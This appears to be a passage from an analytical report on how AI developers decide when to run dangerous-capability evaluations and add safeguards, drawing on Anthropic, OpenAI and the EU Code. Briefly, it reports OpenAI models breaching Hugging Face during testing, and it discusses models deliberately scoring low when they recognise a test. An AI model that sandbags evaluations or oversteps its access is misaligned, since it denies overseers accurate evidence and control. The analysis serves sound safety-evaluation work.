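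Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, developers carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points, which might be a date, an amount of computing power, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model. These evaluations don't have to be as rigorous as the Code requires full ones to be. If the results are worrying, the developer widens or deepens its assessment, or goes through the full process of analysing the risks and deciding whether they are acceptable. Serious incidents and problems that appear after release can prompt the same response.

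Under the Code, the developer must complete the full process before it puts the model on the market, even if a light test gives a reassuring result. Under OpenAI's framework, a low score can excuse the developer from full evaluation. The Code's light tests can only bring the full assessment forward, broaden it, or prompt a new one after release. Fully evaluating every model was wasteful in the running example, where only 2% of models are dangerous. But the Code covers a small number of the most powerful models, and the probability that one of them is dangerous may be well above the 4% testing threshold.

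The early tests are still useful because a model can do harm before it reaches the market. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during safety testing, when no customer was using them. An assessment just before release would have come too late to prevent the breach, but a worrying result from a light test during training might have led to tighter controls beforehand.

### Which triggers are signs of danger

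The rules mix the four kinds of trigger in different ways:

| Rule | What can start the closer look | Kind of trigger | Sign of a particular capability? | Reason given for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Automated test scores, then the advisory group's choice | Score, discretion | Yes | None |
| Google, early-warning tests | A score above the alert threshold | Score | Yes | To give notice before the next tests |
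| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold effective compute, six months, or an officer's decision | Resources, calendar, discretion | No | For six months only |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Calendar, discretion | No | None |
| Microsoft | Scores on general benchmarks | Score | Only loosely | None |
| EU Code | Results of light tests, or the approach of release | Score, calendar | Only the test results | Developers must justify their trigger points |

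OpenAI and Google begin a closer look on indicator evidence, and Anthropic's schedule requires no evidence of danger at all. A developer that waited for a warrant, meaning good reason to believe a model was dangerous, would be stricter about starting an investigation than any of these companies.

Dates and computing power can still be good triggers, because they help identify models with a higher prior probability of being dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous just after a full evaluation clears it, and that new tools and training methods add half a percentage point a month. The chance reaches the 4% testing threshold after six months, so the developer should evaluate the model again then. If progress were twice as fast, the developer should do so after three months.

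Computing power works the same way. If models with four times the effective compute of their predecessors had a 5% chance of being dangerous, the fourfold rule would pick out models worth evaluating. On the incremental view, such an increase counts as evidence of danger, since it makes almost every capability more likely. But it is only a reason to run tests, whereas a high score on hacking tasks gives evaluators something to investigate, namely how the model got it.

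It makes sense to use both a schedule and a score. Evaluating models on a schedule covers those that nobody has reason to suspect, including those that a first-stage test would miss. The score then helps a developer decide which of the scheduled models to examine most closely, and for what.

Rules that leave the decision to discretion are the hardest to classify. An expert who has worked with a model for weeks may notice something that no test measures, and that observation would be real indicator evidence for ordering a deep dive. But discretion also lets a committee explain away an inconvenient score. OpenAI reduces this risk by choosing its indicative thresholds before it sees the results, although its advisory group doesn't have to act on them.

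### Where the cut-offs come from

To base a cut-off on the testing threshold, a developer would need at least rough estimates of the test's error rates, the prior and the costs. None of the companies' frameworks sets out such a calculation. Google's reason for its alert threshold is the most relevant because it links the score to the time until the next test, but it doesn't establish how large the safety margin must be. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence and that it was relying on observation and rough predictions.

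The EU Code goes furthest here, since it requires developers to describe and justify their trigger points in the framework they draw up under it. Those descriptions and justifications aren't necessarily public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the framework OpenAI prepares under the Code. Its account of risk assessment gives neither the cut-off scores nor the reasons for them, though the full version may contain both.

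Developers have some good reasons not to publish a cut-off. Tests go out of date quickly, and a developer under pressure might tune a model to score just below a published cut-off. Detailed tests for weapons knowledge could also help people who want to cause harm. But a developer can keep the questions secret and still reveal the score that would have triggered a full evaluation, the score the model got, and how often the test has been wrong.

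Who makes this choice matters because the developer pays for the evaluation and the safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed capability. If a company in the running example counted only the tenth of this loss that it would bear itself, its testing threshold would rise from 4% to 40%. It would then decide, rationally from its own point of view, not to evaluate a model with a 15.5% chance of being dangerous. An outsider who saw only that the model had scored below an unpublished cut-off could not tell that the company had ignored the harm to others.

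## What goes wrong when tests can show neither danger nor safety

A developer can have enough evidence of danger that it can't call a model safe, but not enough to call the model dangerous. What happens next depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put it on the company, which had to "act as though the model has surpassed" a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it. The company then had to add stronger safeguards and check that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

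### The burden of proof

Anthropic had to take four steps to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. First, it had to argue that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways to misuse the model. Second, it needed strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, and it had to check that low scores didn't come from a badly designed test. Third, it had to try to get dangerous help from a version without safety training, using the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. Fourth, it had to make an informal forecast of how much the scores would improve before the next round of tests.

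Each step rules out another way the claim of safety could be wrong, so together they amount to something like Reiss's warrant. Defeating the claim takes much less. An unexpectedly high score can defeat it by making the capability more likely. Discovering that the testers used poor prompts can also defeat it, because this removes the reason for thinking that the model is safe, even though poor prompting is no sign that the model is dangerous.

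In the running example, a flagged model still has an 84.5% chance of lacking the capability, well above Achinstein's threshold of one half. But few people would call a 15.5% chance that a model can help with a biological weapon "unlikely". The policy gave no figure for "unlikely", but if it means less than 5%, a single weak positive result is enough to defeat the claim of safety.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense when a missed capability is much worse than needless safeguards. It also gives the developer a reason to test well. If critics had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could protect its release by testing badly. Under version 2.2, bad tests would have left Anthropic paying for extra safeguards.

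The default isn't always right, though. In the running example, an untested model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, well below the roughly 9% at which safeguards become worthwhile, so safeguards aren't justified if no useful evaluation is available. A developer that can't prove a model is safe still needs some idea of how likely it is to be dangerous.

### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with a stronger set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic said at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

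*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to its next frontier model, even if nobody had yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready early and to start learning from their faults. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to weapons, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards.

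The new safeguards included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. They also included classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block some information about biological weapons. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives figures from a trial of Opus 4 in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That is 2.53 times the internet group's score, below Anthropic's ASL-3 cut-off of 2.8 times, and all the participants made critical mistakes. But the 13-point margin allows for any ratio between about 2 and 3, so the trial couldn't show which side of the cut-off the model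 was on. A developer that needed a positive result before it acted would have done nothing. Anthropic was asking whether it could still make a case for safety, and a result this close to the cut-off did little to support one.

A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, raised scores only 1.7 times, and Anthropic released it with ordinary safeguards.

Nine months later, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. By then it required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general abilities, and it reserved its expensive trials for weaker models, where a result could still change the decision. This fits the cost calculation, in which a developer should apply safeguards without testing if the probability of danger is high enough. Anthropic could in principle reverse the safeguards, but it didn't repeat the planning trial on Opus 4.6, its strongest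 model at the time, so it was no longer collecting some of the evidence that might have led it to do so.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that biological risk was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high.

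The figures in the February Risk Report show how this happens. Human experts score 22.1% on a virology test with images. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, but Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had been willing to release with ordinary safeguards, scored 39.7%. Beating the experts therefore can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. A stricter pass mark would flag fewer models, but nobody knows at what score a model becomes useful to an attacker.

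The research group Epoch AI found the same problem when it reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers. Models had rapidly "saturated" the public tests, scoring too high for the tests to distinguish between them. This included tests designed to measure practical laboratory skills. Epoch AI thought it was hard to say what the high scores meant for real attacks.

Anthropic gives three reasons why its test results are hard to interpret. It doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be. Experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters. And the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, since nobody can safely test the real ones.

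### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic also supported what it called an "extensive wet-lab trial", run in a working biology laboratory, and described the results as ambiguous. It didn't name the trial, but it may have meant the one that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes. That trial was the largest of its kind, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic belongs to, helped fund it. It also appears to be the $1.9 million trial that METR used as an example of cost.

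In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

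Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group grew cells successfully (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

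The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI really doubled the odds, the trial would therefore find no significant difference 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, it would do so about 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 0.67, so this finding alone would lower a 20% probability that AI doubles the odds to about 14%. (The exact counts, which slightly favoured the internet group, would lower it somewhat further.)

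The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. Skilled attackers might get more out of the same models, and newer models might help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic complains that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

### Can a model do an AI researcher's job?

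Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automating AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 2.2 of its policy let the company rule this out by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. But those tasks are much easier than a researcher's whole job, so once a model can do them, the test no longer shows whether it has crossed the threshold.

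When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not reached the automated R&D threshold, it had to rely on assessments "more subjective than we would like", including a survey of its own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Opus 4.6 and earlier models had saturated most of Anthropic's automated R&D tests.

METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, but its report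 didn't warrant it. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR could exist only after people had used the model for a while, so it couldn't inform the decision whether to release the model.

By August, the tests had become even less useful. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Risk Report from that month on an unreleased model. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

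### When nearly every model passes

Suppose models in the running example have improved so much that 99% of those with the dangerous capability and 90% of those without it pass the first-stage test. The likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 9 to 1.1. If 2% of models still have the capability, a positive result raises the probability only to 2.2%, which is below the 4% testing threshold.

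| | Original test, 2% prior | Saturated test, 2% prior | Saturated test, 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models flagged, out of 1,000 | 116 | 902 | 918 |
| Probability after a positive | 15.5% | 2.2% | 21.6% |
| Probability after a negative | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Cost per model of doing nothing | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Cost per model of evaluating flagged models | 6.64 | 36.27 | 38.72 |
| Cost per model of evaluating every model | 40 | 40 | 40 |

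A developer that still follows its old rule will now fully evaluate 902 of 1,000 models, with an average loss of about 36 per model. If it ignored the test and did nothing, the average loss would be 20.

But if models have become much better at the test, they may well have become more dangerous too. If 20% of them have the capability, doing nothing costs 200 per model and evaluating them all costs 40 per model. The saturated test could reduce this to 38.72 by exempting from evaluation the few models that fail it, so it is worth using only if it costs less than 1.28 per model. This saving assumes that the test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models. If it missed 2%, the staged rule would cost 40.64, more than full evaluation. The developer should normally skip the first stage and evaluate every model.

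The developer would struggle to tell from the test results that the prior had changed. When the prior rises from 2% to 20%, the share of models that pass rises only from 90.2% to 91.8%. The developer would have to look for other signs, such as what users manage to do with the models.

Skipping the first stage also makes sense only if the full evaluation works. If it caught only 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless ones, a 20% prior would be too high for evaluating to be the best choice, and the developer should add safeguards straight away. So when the easy tests have saturated and the hard ones are inconclusive, acting as though a model has crossed the threshold may have the lowest expected loss as well as being the cautious choice.

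### Negatives that mean little

A negative result is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have tested positive. Suppose the testers in the running example use poor prompts and tools, so the test catches only 45% of dangerous models instead of 90%. A negative result then lowers the probability of danger from 2% to 1.2%, rather than to 0.2%, and the test misses 11 of the 20 dangerous models instead of two. The cost of the staged rule rises from 6.64 to 15.28 per model.

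This has happened in practice, although nobody knows how much it mattered. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped, but better training might have.

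A negative result can also be weak evidence when there are few testers. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The decision rested mostly on the model's failure to give expert-level ideas and sound judgement in human-run tests. MCNAIR thinks these tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and says only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each expert independently had a 25% chance of noticing a real capability, three experts would all miss it 42% of the time, and nine would all miss it about 8% of the time.

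A model might also score lower than it could because it recognises that it is being tested. The February Risk Report argues that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough at deception to invalidate Anthropic's evidence. This argument is reasonable for that model, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. It also needs evidence other than the test scores, because a model that was good at hiding an ability would score as low as one that lacked it.

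### Two tests with the same blind spot

A second test run to check a doubtful result may share the first test's flaws. Suppose that half of the 98 false alarms in the running example come from something that causes false alarms on both tests, such as questions that reward book knowledge without practical skill. About 16 dangerous models and 54 harmless ones would then test positive twice, so a model with two positives would have a 23% probability of being dangerous, compared with 62% if the tests' errors were independent.

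Agreement between negative results can mislead in the same way. A second, independent negative result would lower the probability of danger from 0.2% to about 0.03%, but if both tests miss the same two dangerous models, the probability is about 0.25%. For example, a model that holds back whenever it recognises a test will get a negative result on every test it recognises, however many are run.

Most of Anthropic's biology tests may share a blind spot, because they use short tasks to stand in for a project that would take an attacker months. A model could pass a virology quiz, a planning exercise and a protocol test and still be of little use to someone in a real laboratory. Running ten more quizzes would not reveal this. The laboratory trial was worth its high cost partly because it could fail for different reasons from the quizzes. Its results were much less alarming than the models' test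 scores, but too few people finished the trial to show how much of the difference was real.

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically. Testers can attack a copy of a real browser and see whether the attack works, without harming anyone. This may be why OpenAI could settle its doubts about Astra in 25 days, while Anthropic was still unsure about Opus 4 after nine months.

### Alarms that people ignore or move

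If a test flags almost every model, people will stop paying attention to it, often with good reason. Suppose the prior is 2% and a developer can run only 116 full evaluations, enough to find 18 dangerous models with the original test. With the saturated test, the developer has to choose 116 of the 902 flagged models and will find two or three dangerous ones, about as many as if it chose from all the models at random.

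Anthropic has in effect retired one such alarm, the virology test. All its models now beat human experts on it, so Anthropic reports the scores only to show a trend. That is better than pretending the comparison with experts still matters, but something has to replace it. Otherwise Anthropic has one fewer way to notice danger just as its models become more capable.

Replacing alarms creates another problem, because the developer bound by a threshold can usually rewrite it. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes gave outsiders more power. Anthropic said that version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Other changes affected the thresholds. In May 2026, version 3.3 revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat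 model of concern". Less than four months later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 lacked the capability that MCNAIR describes as the threshold for such weapons.

This order of events doesn't show that Anthropic did anything improper. A developer that discovers a badly worded threshold should fix it, and Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. But people outside the company can't easily tell whether a threshold was corrected or weakened for convenience. Developers could make this easier by announcing changes before testing the next model and, for one round, reporting results against both the old and new thresholds.

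### The price of precaution

Adding safeguards whenever danger can't be ruled out has drawbacks. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers use extra computing power and will sometimes block legitimate requests. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned users that its safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and some tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two. Fable, the version for general use, won't perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

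These costs add up quickly if the sign of danger is weak enough. Putting safeguards on every model flagged by the saturated test would cost 88 per model at a 2% prior, more than four times the cost of doing nothing. At a 20% prior, the same policy would cost 74, far less than the 200 for doing nothing but more than fully evaluating every model.

Exemptions can reduce the harm to legitimate users. Anthropic's February Risk Report says that one large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers and a few hundred other users have them. But every exemption is a possible way around the safeguards, so Anthropic vets the people who get them.

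Safeguards can also do less good than a developer assumes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 didn't cover its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Treating a model as though it is dangerous offers little protection where the safeguards aren't running.

Anthropic worries most about the political consequences. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. Instead, it says, its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company can reasonably add safeguards to its own model because of a 15% chance of danger, since it has chosen to accept the burden. Asking a government to impose that burden on everyone is harder, especially if rivals can reply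 that the tests don't show any danger. Anthropic's habit of adding safeguards without finding out whether they are necessary doesn't strengthen its case.

This matters more as safeguards become more expensive. Anthropic could afford ASL-3 on its own, but according to a RAND report it cites, protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Suppose needless safeguards in the running example cost 1,000 instead of 100, as much as a missed capability. Without a useful evaluation, a developer should then add safeguards only if the probability of danger exceeded 50%, rather than 9%. At that point the developer would need the kind of evidence Achinstein has in mind. Better tests would also be worth far more, since the most a developer should ever pay for a perfect evaluation would rise from about 91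 to 500.
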